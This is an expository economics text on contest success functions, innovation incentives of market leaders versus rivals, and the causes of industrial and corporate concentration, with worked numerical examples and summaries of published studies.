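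Increasing returns limit the number of contestants. If m is above 1 and the same for all contestants, at most m/(m − 1) of them can be active. At m = 1.5 the limit is three, and three identical contestants together spend as much as the prize is worth.

### When the difference in spending counts

In a ratio contest, a side that spends nothing loses everything to a rival that spends anything at all. Hirshleifer thought this unrealistic for many conflicts. A country that surrenders may keep something, because the victor will find it hard to locate and seize all the spoils. He also argued that in war, reinforcements are most valuable when they turn a slightly smaller army into a slightly larger one. The curve of a side's success against its own spending should therefore be steepest when the two sides are equal, but in a ratio contest with m above 1 it is steepest before that point.

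His alternative makes the chance of winning depend on the difference in spending:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(k(y − x))),

where k is positive and measures how much a given difference matters. This is an S-shaped curve with its inflection point at x = y. As evidence, Hirshleifer cites a study of battles between Allied and German forces in the Second World War, in which the inflection point was usually close to equality. The study's author thought that it was slightly off because German units fought more effectively.

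In this contest, peace, where neither side spends anything, can be an equilibrium. The slope of the curve is k/4 when the two sides spend equally, so the first pound adds kV/4 to a side's expected prize. If k is 0.04 and the prize is 100, the first pound adds one pound and further pounds add less, so neither side gains by spending and each expects 50. With a higher k or a larger prize, the first pound would be worth spending, and peace would no longer be an equilibrium. Peace is never an equilibrium in a ratio contest, because when the rival spends nothing, the smallest payment raises a side's chance of winning from 50% to 100%.

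One side may also spend nothing. Suppose k is still 0.04, but the prize is worth 400 to one side and 100 to the other. The first side spends 65.8 and wins with probability 93.3%. The second spends nothing and keeps a 6.7% chance, worth 6.7. Matching its rival's 65.8 would give it an even chance, worth only 50. In a ratio contest with m = 1 and the same valuations, the stronger side spends 64, while the weaker spends 16 and wins a fifth of the time. If the valuations are closer together but not equal, the difference contest may have no equilibrium in fixed amounts, in which case at least one side has to randomise its spending.

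Hirshleifer suggested the ratio formula for battles on open ground with full information, and the difference formula where there are refuges, poor information or a tired victor. Under the ratio formula, spending £20 against £10 gives the same odds as spending £20 million against £10 million. Under the difference formula, a £10 lead has the same effect whether the rival spends £10 or £10 million, which seems implausible. Corchón objects that the odds under a fixed difference formula change if one counts the money in cents instead of dollars.

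### Unequal rivals

In a ratio contest the weaker side seldom gives up entirely, but inequality still reduces spending. If m is 1 and the prize is worth V₁ to one side and V₂ to the other, Corchón's formulas imply that they spend

V₁²V₂/(V₁ + V₂)² and V₁V₂²/(V₁ + V₂)²,

which add up to V₁V₂/(V₁ + V₂). When both valuations are 100, each side spends 25. When they are 100 and 25, the sides spend 16 and 4, so the total falls from 50 to 20. The weaker side has less to gain and cuts its spending. The stronger side then needs less money to stay ahead, so it cuts back too, although the prize is worth as much to it as before.

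Inequality has a larger effect when the contest is more decisive.

| | Total spending, valuations of 100 and 100 | Total spending, valuations of 100 and 25 | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| m = 0.5 | 25 | 13.9 | 44% |
| m = 1 | 50 | 20 | 60% |
| All-pay auction | 100 | 15.6 | 84% |

In the all-pay auction, the weaker side never spends more than 25, so the stronger side can guarantee a win by spending slightly more. The weaker side spends nothing three-quarters of the time. Equal rivals therefore spend more when a contest is more decisive, but very unequal rivals may spend less in an all-pay auction than in a lottery.

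A side may also be weaker because its effort costs more. Suppose both sides value the prize at 100, m is 1, and one side pays four times as much as the other for the same effort. Both then spend 16, but the stronger side gets four times the effort for its money and wins 80% of the time. Total spending is 32, down from 50 when both sides have equal costs. This drop is smaller than when the weaker side values the prize less.

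The stronger side benefits when its rival is discouraged. If one side values the prize at 100 and its rival's valuation falls from 100 to 25, the first side's spending falls from 25 to 16, its chance of winning rises from 50% to 80%, and its expected payoff rises from 25 to 64. That is more than the 50 it would expect from tossing a coin for the prize. Corchón shows that the stronger side prefers the contest to the coin toss once its valuation is more than about 2.4 times its rival's. With equal valuations, both sides would prefer the coin toss. A side with a large enough advantage therefore has a reason to oppose a truce. If rivals meet repeatedly, a side may also invest now to discourage the other later.

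With many contestants, a small advantage can exclude others. Cornes and Hartley consider contests in which some contestants get more score per pound than others. At m = 1, if at least eleven contestants get 10% more score per pound than anyone else, nobody outside that group spends anything, but the group still spends at least 91% of the prize's value.

When m is above 1, the contestants who stay in aren't always the most effective ones. If the prize is 100, m = 2 and two identical contestants each spend 50, a newcomer can't make a profit even if its score is up to twice as high as theirs for the same spending. It would have to spend a great deal to get past the low part of its S-shaped curve, and the prize is too small to cover that while the other two keep spending.

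### How far discouragement depends on the formula

Under the ratio formula, when one side is ahead, more spending by that side discourages its rival by making the rival's next pound less effective. Suppose m is 1 and the trailing side spends £10. If the leader spends £20, the trailing side's next pound adds about 2.2 percentage points to its chance of winning. If the leader spends £30, it adds only about 1.9 points. *Suppression and Empowerment in Contests* (Sorokin and Matros, 2026) calls this effect *suppression* and shows that it holds in the ratio contest for every positive m.

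They argue that real contests can also work the other way, which they call *empowerment*. In a patent race with strong patents, the leader's research may close off the most promising methods to its rival. If patents are weak and knowledge spreads easily, that research may instead make the rival's next experiment more productive. A politician's heavy spending could likewise attract donors who want to back the winner, or journalists who want to scrutinise the favourite.

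To allow for both, Sorokin and Matros use the formula

p = 1/2 + (x − y)(c − b(x + y) + axy),

where b and c are positive. The contest has suppression if a is positive and empowerment if a is negative. If a is zero, a side's best spending doesn't depend on what its rival does, so a strong side would have no reason to relax against a weak one.

In a model where each side knows its own costs but not its rival's, and both costs come from the same distribution, a wider spread of costs lowers average effort under suppression and raises it under empowerment. This holds as long as every type of contestant spends something. Under empowerment, a side that turns out to be behind is in a less hopeless position because the leader's spending makes the trailing side's spending more effective.

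This is a reason not to assume that discouragement occurs in all contests, but it doesn't overturn the example of 100 against 25. In Sorokin and Matros's model, costs are equal whenever they are public, so the paper doesn't test what happens when both sides know that one is stronger. The formula also gives probabilities below 0 or above 1 when spending is very unequal. Sorokin and Matros have to cut it off there, so it is least informative about the most lopsided contests. They give reasons to expect suppression or empowerment in particular industries, but they don't measure either.

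### Splitting the prize

The rivals have less reason to spend if the loser also gets something. Suppose the winner receives W and the loser receives L. A side that spends x has an expected payoff of

L + p(W − L) − x.

Each side receives at least L whether it wins or loses, so only the gap W − L affects how much it spends. The earlier result therefore applies with W − L in place of V, and two identical sides each spend m(W − L)/4, provided m is no more than 2.

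| Winner's and loser's prizes (m = 1) | Gap | Spending by each side | Expected payoff of each side |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 and 0 | 100 | 25 | 25 |
| 80 and 20 | 60 | 15 | 35 |
| 60 and 40 | 20 | 5 | 45 |
| 50 and 50 | 0 | 0 | 50 |

The total prize is 100 in every row. An employer who wants its sales staff to work hard may prefer the first row, while two countries that could agree to share a disputed oil field would prefer the last. Spending depends on the product of decisiveness and the gap between the prizes. With m = 2 and prizes of 75 and 25, each side spends 25, the same as with m = 1 and a single prize of 100. A treaty that halves the gap therefore does not reduce spending if the contest also becomes twice as decisive.

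In a *share contest*, the contest success function determines what fraction of the prize each side gets, so there are no fixed first and second prizes. If both sides care only about their average amount of money, they spend as much as they would if one side won the whole prize, because half of 100 is worth the same to them as an even chance of 100. With m = 1, they still spend 25 each. Sharing the prize reduces their spending only if it makes the division less sensitive to what each side spends.

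The result changes when the contestants' satisfaction from the prize has diminishing returns, a case that *Rent dissipation in share contests* (Dickson, MacKenzie and Sekeris, 2020) studies. Suppose that z thousand pounds of prize money gives √z units of satisfaction, and that each thousand pounds of spending reduces satisfaction by one unit. Two sides competing for a prize of £8,000 would spend £707 each if the winner took everything, but only £500 each in a share contest, where they divide the prize. In the share contest each side already expects £4,000, so the next pound is worth less to it than the first.

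On the same assumptions, a small prize can attract more spending than it is worth. If the prize is £80, each side spends £50 to get a share of £40, so dissipation is 125%, compared with 12.5% for the £8,000 prize. Dickson and colleagues use this pattern to explain why lobbyists often spend very little compared with the value of the policies they try to influence, while participants in laboratory contests, where the prizes are small, usually spend more than the standard theory predicts. In one shared-prize experiment they cite, the excess was about 30%.

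The explanation assumes that people feel differently about money won and money spent. Somebody who cares a great deal about gaining £40 would normally care at least as much about losing £50. The assumption is easier to accept when the contestants put in time or effort instead of cash. Contestants who overspend in pounds also aren't necessarily worse off than if they had stayed out. Dickson and colleagues propose instead measuring the loss in satisfaction compared with the best possible division without any spending. By that measure, the £80 contest and the £8,000 contest are equally wasteful, each destroying 25% of the satisfaction the two sides could have had.

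## When a leader invests more than its rivals

Firms usually compete for many years, and a firm that lowers its costs this year starts the next one ahead. A small early lead will tend to grow if the leader then has more reason to invest than its rivals do, and the rivals will tend to catch up if it has less. There are good arguments for both outcomes.

### Replacing one's own profits

In *Allocation of Resources for Invention*, Arrow (1962) compared what a cheaper production process is worth to a monopolist and to an independent inventor who licenses it to competing firms. Suppose customers buy 10 − p units at price p, and each unit costs 6 to make. A monopolist would charge 8, sell 2 units and make a profit of 4, while competing firms would charge 6, sell 4 units and make no profit.

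| Cost per unit with the invention | Monopolist's gain | Inventor's royalties from competing firms |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.25 | 4 |
| 1 | 16.25 | 20.25 |

If the cost falls to 1, a monopolist's best price is 5.50, below the old cost of 6. Economists call such an invention *drastic*, because nobody using the old process can compete. The inventor can collect the whole monopoly profit of 20.25 in royalties. The monopolist would also earn 20.25, but it would lose its existing profit of 4, a loss called the *replacement effect*, so it would gain only 16.25.

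If the cost falls only to 5, the inventor can charge a royalty of at most 1 per unit, since the firms would otherwise go back to the old process. The royalty on 4 units is 4. The monopolist gains less, partly because it saves money on fewer units. Arrow proves that the monopolist gains less than the inventor however large or small the cost reduction.

Arrow assumed that nobody else could invent in the monopolist's market, so his monopolist faces no threat. He also assumed that an inventor could license the process to everyone. Gilbert (2006), in *Looking for Mr. Schumpeter*, points out that an inventor who can't license gains only from the savings on its own output, which favours large firms. New products complicate the comparison further, because a monopolist can sell the old and new versions side by side at different prices. In the *Product Innovation Incentives* model, a monopolist gains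 more from a new product than a firm that would have to compete with the old one, but only if the new product is better.

### Keeping a rival out

In 1982 Gilbert and David Newbery considered what happens when somebody else can invent. Suppose an incumbent earns 100 as a monopolist, and an entrant could patent a substitute, after which each would earn 30. The entrant would pay up to 30 for the patent. The incumbent would pay up to 70, because its profit would fall by that much if the entrant got the patent, so it would outbid the entrant even if it never intended to sell the substitute. This *pre-emption effect* favours the incumbent whenever a monopoly earns more than two competing firms together, here 100 against 60.

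The argument assumes that whoever spends more is sure to get the patent. Reinganum (1984), in *Uncertain Innovation and the Persistence of Monopoly*, replied with a model of uncertain research in which the incumbent invests less than the challenger and so wins the patent less than half the time.

Adding uncertainty to the example shows how both results can arise. Suppose each firm has one chance to develop the substitute, and a coin toss decides who gets the patent if both succeed. The table shows how much each firm would gain if it were certain to succeed instead of certain to fail.

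| Rival's chance of success | Incumbent's gain | Entrant's gain |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 7 | 27 |
| 60% | 21 | 21 |
| 100% | 35 | 15 |

The incumbent has a lot to protect when its rival will probably succeed, but little reason to spend when the rival will probably fail, because it will probably keep its 100 anyway.

A drastic invention raises the entrant's incentive to invest relative to the incumbent's. Suppose it would give either firm a monopoly worth 150 and leave the other with nothing. The entrant then gains more from success than the incumbent does, unless each faces a rival that is certain to succeed, in which case each gains 75. So the pre-emption effect is stronger when a capable rival threatens to enter and both firms would stay in business afterwards. The replacement effect is stronger when the invention is drastic or entry is unlikely.

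Salant (1982), in *Comment on Gilbert and Newbery's "Preemptive patenting and the persistence of monopoly"*, objects that the winner might sell the patent. In the example, if the entrant sold it to the incumbent at any price between 30 and 70, both would earn more than if they competed. Salant finds that if firms can trade patents, an entrant that is more efficient at research always wins the race. The incumbent may still end up with a monopoly, but by buying the patent from the entrant rather than by spending more on research.

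An incumbent also isn't necessarily ahead in research. In Reinganum's 1985 model of successive inventions, which Rasmusen (1989) discusses in *A Theory of Rivalry*, the current incumbent has no advantage in finding the next one. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* similarly points out that in several earlier models, no firm can pull ahead because past research doesn't affect its present chance of making a discovery. A lead is more likely to grow when each investment improves on what the firm already has.

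### Why the leader gains more from the same improvement

Suppose two firms make the same product. Each decides how much to produce, and the price is 10 minus their total output. In this model, named after the French economist Antoine Augustin Cournot, each firm's profit is

(a − 2c_own + c_rival)²/9,

where a is 10, c_own is the firm's cost per unit and c_rival is the other firm's.

| | Leader (cost 3) | Laggard (cost 4) |
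|---|---|---|
| Units sold | 2.67 | 1.67 |
| Profit per unit | 2.67 | 1.67 |
| Total profit | 7.1 | 2.8 |
| Total profit after cutting its own cost by 1 | 11.1 | 5.4 |
| Gain | 4.0 | 2.7 |

When either firm cuts its cost by 1, it sells two-thirds of a unit more and its profit per unit rises by two-thirds of that amount. The leader gains more from the same cut because it sells more units at the higher profit and earns more on each extra sale. Its profit is convex in the cost reduction, so a second cut of 1 would add 4.9, more than the first. Shapiro (2012), in *Competition and Innovation*, likewise notes that large firms can have more reason to improve their processes because they apply each improvement to more output.

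This can outweigh diminishing returns in research. Suppose it costs 2y² to lower the cost per unit by y, so each further reduction is more expensive than the last. If the two firms choose their investments at the same time, the leader lowers its cost by 1.06 and the laggard by 0.56. The gap between their costs widens from 1 to 1.5, and the leader's share of sales rises from 62% to 65%.

In *Self-Reinforcing Market Dominance*, Halbheer, Fehr and colleagues (2008) tested a model of this kind in a laboratory, with participants playing firms that started with different costs. As predicted, the leaders invested most and the laggards least. Participants invested more than the equilibrium amounts, and the leaders exceeded them by the most, so the gap between leaders and laggards was wider than predicted. When part of each firm's improvement spilled over to its rivals, every firm had less reason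 to invest and invested less, but the leaders still invested most. The results suggest that people respond to these incentives when nothing offsets them. The experiment can't show how often something does offset them, because a given improvement cost every firm the same and each game had only one round of investment.

### Conditions for increasing dominance

Athey and Schmutzler (2001), in *Investment and market dominance*, look for general conditions under which leaders invest more. They call it *weak increasing dominance* when firms in better positions invest at least as much as those behind them, and *strong increasing dominance* when the leaders' market shares also grow. A firm's position can be its costs, its quality or its stock of loyal customers. Their main result is that weak increasing dominance occurs if

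- a firm gains more from investing when its own position is better,
- it gains less when a rival's position is better,
- it gains less when a rival invests more, and
- investing isn't much more expensive for the leader.

The result also requires that firms differ only in their positions and that they either ignore the future or commit to an investment plan at the start.

A leader can invest more than its rivals without gaining market share. If the investment attracts new customers to the industry, its rivals may grow as well. The leader's share is more likely to rise when firms mainly take customers from one another, as they often do through advertising.

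Several forces work against the leader. One is that imitation can cost less than discovery. In the Cournot example, cutting costs by 1 is worth 4.0 to the leader and 2.7 to the laggard. If the leader has to spend 5 to discover how to do it, while the laggard can copy the leader's existing methods for 2, only the laggard will invest. The leader may also have already made the easy improvements, so the same spending achieves less.

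A radically new technology can make the leader's experience irrelevant. Suppose a new process lets either firm produce at a cost of 2 per unit. If only one firm switches, it gains 4.0 if it is the leader and 6.2 if it is the laggard.

If only one of them can have the process, each also has to consider what it would lose if the other got it. The leader would then pay up to 7.1 and the laggard up to 7.2, so the laggard would outbid it. But if the two firms competed on price instead of quantity, the one with the lower cost would take every customer. The new process would then be worth 12 to the leader and 7 to the laggard, and the leader would win. Rasmusen describes a 1986 model by John Vickers with the same pattern. In that model, the lead changes hands if the industry earns more when the follower's costs fall, and the leader stays ahead if the firm with higher costs earns nothing.

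Loyal customers can make a leader less aggressive. Athey and Schmutzler discuss a 1992 model by Beggs and Klemperer in which customers find it costly to change supplier. A firm with many such customers would lose revenue on all of them by cutting its price, so it keeps its price high. Its smaller rival therefore attracts more of the new customers.

Increasing dominance may also fail when firms are patient and adjust their plans as they go. A patient firm considers how its investment today will affect what its rivals invest later. With three or more firms, these reactions can help a laggard, because discouraging one rival may encourage another.

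### Learning by doing

Firms often get better at making a product by making it. Suppose two firms each have a unit cost of 5, which falls to 3 for a firm that has made its first unit. Three customers arrive one after another, and each buys one unit from the cheaper seller. The firm that makes the first sale can then undercut its rival by charging just under 5, and earn about 2 from each of the two remaining customers. Both firms are therefore willing to charge the first customer as little as about 1, losing 4 on that unit.

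After the first sale, only the firm that missed it can still lower its cost by learning, but it has no reason to sell to the second customer at a loss. That sale would lower its cost to 3, the same as the leader's, and competition for the third customer would leave neither firm with a profit. The leader does have a reason to compete for the second customer, because if its rival made that sale, the leader would lose its profit on the third.

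Cabral and Riordan (1994) studied a market like this with no fixed end. Athey and Schmutzler report that the leader in that model always had the stronger incentive, even though learning could be more effective for the laggard. In Athey and Schmutzler's own version, where total sales can rise as prices fall, dominance increases as long as the learning curve is nearly straight. It may not increase if the leader's learning slows down and firms care enough about the future.

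In the example, the three customers pay about 11 in total, compared with 15 without any learning, because firms competing for the lead pass the whole saving on to them. Selling below cost can therefore benefit customers, even though it can look like an attempt to drive a rival out of business. Customers might not do as well if there were more than three of them, or if the leader could later raise its price above 5.

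### Catching up one step at a time

In the step-by-step models of Philippe Aghion and his co-authors, a laggard has to draw level with the leader before it can move ahead. Suppose a firm earns 100 when it is ahead, 30 when the two are level and nothing when it is behind. A level firm then gains 70 by moving ahead, and a laggard gains 30 by drawing level. If competition becomes fiercer and level firms earn only 10 each, these gains become 90 and 10. Fiercer competition therefore gives level firms more reason to innovate and laggards less. In data on British firms, Aghion and co-authors (2005) found that innovation was highest at intermediate levels of competition.

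*Low Interest Rates, Market Power, and Productivity Growth* (Liu, Mian and Sufi, 2019) uses a similar model to study interest rates. In its simplest version, two firms that are level earn ½ each. A firm one step ahead earns 1 while the follower earns nothing, and a two-step lead is permanent. Each firm chooses the average rate η at which it advances and pays η²/2. A permanent lead is worth 1/r, where r is the interest rate, or 10 at a rate of 10% and 50 at a rate of 2%.

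Solving their equations gives the following values of η when one firm is a step ahead.

| Interest rate | Leader | Follower | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.8 | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| 2% | 19.0 | 9.5 | 9.5 |

If the leader succeeds, its lead becomes permanent, whereas a follower that succeeds only draws level and then faces an expensive fight to get ahead. A lower interest rate intensifies that fight by making the final prize more valuable. The leader invests to avoid the fight, while the prospect of it discourages the follower from investing.

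Liu and colleagues prove that the difference between the two firms grows without limit as the interest rate approaches zero. The relative difference hardly changes in this small example, though, because the leader advances about twice as fast as the follower at both 2% and 10%. The follower also invests more at 2% than at 10%. The effects are larger in their full model, where the gap between the firms can have many steps. As the interest rate approaches zero in that model, followers become so discouraged that markets grow more concentrated and productivity growth falls.

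As evidence, they point out that real interest rates in advanced economies fell by about 4.5 percentage points between 1985 and 2015, while markets became more concentrated and productivity growth eventually slowed. The timing fits the theory but doesn't establish the cause. Other economists attribute the same trends to a slower spread of technology from leaders to followers, or to information technology that helps efficient firms expand. The theory also depends on followers having to catch up gradually, because a follower that could leap ahead would avoid the intense competition between equals.

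A low interest rate has the same effect in these models as greater patience, because both make future profits count for more. Whether this favours the leader depends on the model. It helps the leader in Liu and colleagues' model, where a lead can become permanent, but it can undermine increasing dominance in Athey and Schmutzler's.

### Leaders that lost their place

Halbheer and colleagues cite two industries in which leaders failed to stay ahead. The lead in commercial jet aircraft has changed several times since the Second World War, and IBM lost its early dominance of personal computers in the 1980s.

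IBM's personal computer was easy to copy. IBM built it largely from parts that other firms could also buy, so rivals could sell compatible computers without repeating much of its work. Microsoft, which supplied the operating system, built a much more durable lead in the same industry.

Aircraft makers' costs fall considerably with experience, which should favour the leader, but much of that experience is specific to one design. Douglas was the leading maker of propeller airliners. When airlines switched to jets in the late 1950s, Douglas and Boeing both had to build up experience with a new type of aircraft, and Boeing overtook Douglas.

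Disk drives illustrate how existing customers can hold a leader back. In a 1997 study, Clayton Christensen described established manufacturers that kept improving the large drives their customers wanted, while newcomers sold smaller drives for new kinds of computer. The small drives later became good enough for the established manufacturers' customers too. Shapiro cites the study as evidence that firms without an installed base of customers may be freer to innovate. Also in 1997, Josh Lerner found that disk drive makers trailing the leader in storage density tended to innovate more than the leader.

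Other leaders have extended their leads. Halbheer and colleagues mention Wal-Mart in discount retailing, Elsevier in academic publishing and Google in search. Neither list shows which outcome is more common, because people tend to choose striking examples. Mergers, regulation and luck also affect who leads an industry, so it is hard to isolate the effect of the initial lead.

Gilbert surveyed the broader evidence and found modest support for the idea that process innovations are more profitable for large businesses. He found little evidence that monopoly promotes new products, and some evidence that competition does. These findings roughly match what the models imply. A large firm can apply a cheaper process to everything it already makes, but a new product may replace its existing sales and make its experience less useful.

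## Why industries and fortunes concentrate

Some industries would have few firms even if no firm had a head start. The cause may be production costs, the value customers get from one another, or how many people one talented person can serve. Large firms can also emerge by chance, so concentration alone is not evidence of increasing returns.

### Fixed costs and natural monopoly

Suppose a town has 10,000 households. A water company spends £1 million a year on pipes however many customers it has, plus £50 a year for each household it supplies. If one company serves the whole town, its average cost is £150 per household. If two companies each lay a full set of pipes and serve half the town, their average cost is £250. An industry is a *natural monopoly* when one firm can supply the whole market more cheaply than two or more could.

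A second water company would struggle to survive. Once both have laid their pipes, each gains by winning a customer at any price above £50, the cost of serving one more household, but at prices close to £50 neither recovers its £1 million. An entrant that foresees this will stay away, which lets the first company charge well over £150. A regulator can cap the price, but a £50 cap would make the company lose £1 million a year.

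Most firms' average costs eventually stop falling as they grow. Suppose a bakery that makes q loaves a day has costs of 100 + q²/100 pounds. Its average cost is lowest at 100 loaves, when each costs £2. In a village that buys 120 loaves a day, one bakery would spend £244 and two would spend a total of £272, so a single bakery is cheaper even though it makes more than 100 loaves. In a town that buys 1,000 loaves a day, ten bakeries can supply them most cheaply. With costs like these, an industry becomes less concentrated as its market grows.

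### Quality spending that grows with the market

John Sutton explained in *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (1991) why some industries stay concentrated however large their markets become. In a simple version of his model, n equal firms share total sales of S, and each earns S/n² before paying its fixed costs. Firms enter until these earnings just cover the fixed costs. With a fixed setup cost of 100 per firm, sales of 1,600 support four firms and sales of 160,000 support forty.

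Suppose firms also choose the quality of their product, and a 1% improvement raises fixed costs by about 4.5%. Better quality attracts customers from rivals, and those customers are worth more in a larger market, so every firm spends more as the market grows.

| Total sales | Firms, if each pays a setup cost of 100 | Firms, if they compete on quality | Quality spending per firm |
|---|---|---|---|
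| 1,600 | 4 | 4 | 100 |
| 6,400 | 8 | 4 | 400 |
| 160,000 | 40 | 4 | 10,000 |

Spending on quality has steeply diminishing returns in this example, since spending 100 times as much makes the product only 2.8 times as good. The industry stays concentrated anyway, because a newcomer would have to match what existing firms spend.

Sutton compared twenty food and drink industries across six countries. Larger markets could be less concentrated in industries where firms advertised little, such as salt and sugar, but in industries where firms advertised heavily, the leading firms kept a substantial share even in the largest markets.

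### Network effects and lock-in

A product has a *network effect* if it becomes more useful to each customer as other people adopt it. W. Brian Arthur showed in 1989 how network effects can give one product the whole market by accident. Suppose half of all buyers value video format A £35 more than format B, and the other half value B £35 more than A. Each earlier sale of a format adds £10 to its value, because more shops will stock films for it. Buyers arrive in random order and consider past sales but not future ones.

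At first, everyone buys the format they prefer. But once A is four sales ahead, its £40 advantage outweighs the £35 preference for B, and nobody buys B again. On average, one format gets that far ahead after 16 sales, and each is equally likely to do so.

The market can also settle on the worse product. Suppose everyone agrees that A is worth 10 + 0.1n and B is worth 4 + 0.3n, where n is the number of people who already have that format. The first buyer chooses A, which makes A more attractive to the next buyer, so everyone after that chooses A too. After 100 sales A is worth 20, although B would have been worth 34 if the same 100 people had bought it.

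Economists disagree about how often this happens. The economic historian Paul David argued in 1985 that typists still used the QWERTY keyboard because they had already learned it, although a better layout existed. Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis replied in 1990 that the tests favouring the other layout were unreliable. The owner of a better product can also overcome a rival's small lead by charging less at the start. If network benefits stop growing before they outweigh people's own preferences, say at £30 in the video example, both formats survive.

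### Superstars and the span of control

Sherwin Rosen argued in *The Economics of Superstars* (1981) that small differences in talent can lead to huge differences in pay. Suppose one comedian's show is worth £11 to each listener and another's is worth £10. If each fills a 500-seat theatre, they earn £5,500 and £5,000 a night. Now suppose they sell recordings instead, a million people each want one, and copies cost nothing to make. Competition pushes the weaker comedian's price down to almost nothing, and the better one can sell to everybody at just under £1 more, so she earns about £1 million and her rival earns nothing.

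Two conditions together make pay convex in talent. Customers must be unwilling to accept a larger amount of mediocre work in place of good work, and the performer must be able to serve many people at little extra cost. A hairdresser who is 10% better than the rest can't become a superstar this way, because each haircut takes up her time.

Managers are somewhere in between, because a good decision at the top can improve the work of thousands of employees, but a manager's attention is limited. In *On the Size Distribution of Business Firms* (1978), Robert Lucas assumed that a manager's output grows less than proportionally with the workers and equipment under them. Without this limit on the *span of control*, the most able manager would run the entire economy. Instead, more able managers run larger firms, and if the diminishing returns are mild, small differences in ability lead to large differences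 in firm size, as they did for projects sharing a budget.

Lucas also expected firms to grow as countries became richer. Higher wages lead the least able managers to close their businesses and become employees, which leaves fewer managers with more workers each.

### Giants by chance

A few firms can come to dominate without any of these advantages. In 1931 the French engineer Robert Gibrat proposed that a firm's percentage growth is random and unrelated to its size. A firm with a million pounds of sales would then be as likely to grow by 20% as a firm with a billion.

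Suppose all firms start at the same size, and the logarithm of each firm's size changes every year by a random amount with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 0.2. The largest 1% of firms have 1% of the total at the start, 9% after 25 years, 18% after 50 and 37% after 100. No firm is better than any other, and doubling a firm's inputs would only double its output. The gaps arise because growth compounds and a few firms happen to have many more good years than bad ones.

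Firms don't follow Gibrat's law exactly. Young and small firms that survive tend to grow faster than large ones, and their growth varies more. But the law is close enough that the existence of a few very large firms is weak evidence for increasing returns. Better evidence would be lower unit costs in larger firms, or products that gain value as more people use them.

### A century of rising concentration

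*100 Years of Rising Corporate Concentration* (Kwon, Ma and Zimmermann, 2024) estimates how much of American business belongs to the largest 1% and 0.1% of corporations. It uses tax statistics from 1918 to 2018, which group corporations by size.

Between 1931 and 2018, the largest 1% of corporations increased their share of all corporate assets from 70% to 97%. The largest 0.1% went from 47% to 88%. The timing of these increases differed between industries, as the top 1%'s average shares in three decades show.

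| Share of assets held by the largest 1% of corporations | 1930s | 1970s | 2010s |
|---|---|---|---|
| All corporations | 72% | 85% | 97% |
| Manufacturing | 67% | 85% | 95% |
| Mining | 54% | 78% | 93% |
| Services | 46% | 57% | 87% |
| Retail and wholesale trade | 49% | 54% | 86% |
| Agriculture | 33% | 31% | 47% |

The number of corporations rose from 463,000 in 1930 to 5.8 million in 2010, so the top 1% grew from about 4,600 companies to 58,000. Adding many tiny companies could therefore raise the top 1%'s share without any change among the large ones. To check for this, Kwon and colleagues also measured the share of the top 1% within the top 10%, and the share of a fixed number of the largest businesses. Both measures showed similar trends.

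Large firms' shares of assets and sales have grown far more than their share of employees. The top 1% of corporations made 60% of sales in 1959 and 80% in 2018. The top 1% of employers had 55% of all employees in 1979 and around 60% in the 2010s.

Chance could account for part of this, because under Gibrat's law random differences in firms' growth raise concentration even when nothing else changes. But chance doesn't explain the differences between industries well. Nearly all the main sectors that were most concentrated in the 1930s were still the most concentrated in the 2010s, with a rank correlation above 0.9. That suggests lasting differences in how industries work.

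National concentration also doesn't show how much choice a customer has. Suppose ten towns of equal size each have one grocer. If one grocer opens shops in the other nine towns and takes half the customers there, its share of national sales rises from 10% to 55%, but customers in those nine towns now have two shops to choose from instead of one.

### Scale, technology or weak competition

In *Concentrating on the Fall of the Labor Share*, Autor, Dorn and colleagues (2017) used US Economic Census data since 1982 and found that sales had become more concentrated within industries across much of the private sector. They describe "winner take most" competition, in which a few very profitable firms gain market share.

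These *superstar firms* also help explain why wages have fallen as a share of national income. Suppose the leading firm in an industry pays 50% of its income in wages and the others pay 70%. If the leader grows from 20% of the industry to 40%, the industry's wage share falls from 66% to 62%, even though no firm has changed the share it pays. As this explanation predicts, Autor, Dorn and colleagues found in *The Fall of the Labor Share and the Rise of Superstar Firms* that the wage share fell most in the industries where concentration rose most, and that it fell mainly because sales shifted to firms with lower wage shares.

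On this account, globalisation or new technology helps the most productive firms win customers. Others blame weak competition. Covarrubias, Gutiérrez and Philippon argued in 2020 that both explanations are right, but for different periods. They found that rising concentration came with tougher price competition and more productive leading firms in the 1990s, but with higher prices, less investment and slower productivity growth after 2000.

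Growth in international trade cannot explain why US manufacturing became more concentrated in the first half of the twentieth century, because trade did not grow relative to the US economy in that period. The fall in interest rates since the 1980s, which may favour market leaders, also came too late to explain the earlier rise. In a 2021 draft, Kwon and colleagues reported that concentration rose most in the industries and periods with heavy investment in research and information technology, as one would expect from Sutton's theory. They added in a later draft that output grew faster in the industries where concentration rose more. If monopolists had simply restricted supply to raise prices, output would have grown more slowly in those industries.

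Profits are harder to interpret. Kwon and colleagues find no long-run trend in profits as a share of sales, and no widening gap between the top 1% and other corporations. Market power could still have grown, because firms with larger fixed costs need higher prices to break even. De Loecker, Eeckhout and Unger estimated in 2020 that average prices at listed American companies had risen from 21% above marginal cost in 1980 to 61% above it. If fixed costs also rose, prices could have risen this much relative to marginal cost without profits rising as a share of sales, and scale and market power would have grown together. Kwon and colleagues draw no conclusion about market power from their data.

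### Why capital has had diminishing returns

Fortunes grow when their owners reinvest the income, so how concentrated wealth becomes depends partly on whether the rate of return on capital falls as capital accumulates. *Capital* here means everything productive apart from labour, such as machines, buildings and software. Adding more of it can bring smaller returns. For example, a second lathe is less useful than the first if there is only one worker to operate it.

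Suppose output is K^0.33 × L^0.67, where K is capital and L is labour. The marginal return on capital is then proportional to (K/L)^(−0.67), so doubling the capital per worker reduces it by about 37%. The same doubling raises wages by 26%.

How quickly the return falls depends on the *elasticity of substitution*, which measures how readily firms replace workers with machines when machines become relatively cheaper. The formula above has an elasticity of 1. In the table, capital starts with a third of all income, and then capital per worker doubles.

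| Elasticity of substitution | Return per unit of capital | Total income from capital | Wages | Capital's share of income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −64% | −28% | +44% | 20% |
| 1 | −37% | +26% | +26% | 33% |
| 2 | −20% | +61% | +14% | 41% |
| Infinite (machines fully replace workers) | no change | +100% | no change | 50% |

If the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor is below 1, the owners of capital as a group lose income by accumulating more of it, and workers gain. If machines fully replace workers, each new machine adds as much as the last. Doubling the stock of machines two more times would then raise capital's share of income from 50% to 67% and then to 80%.

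### Capital in the 22nd Century

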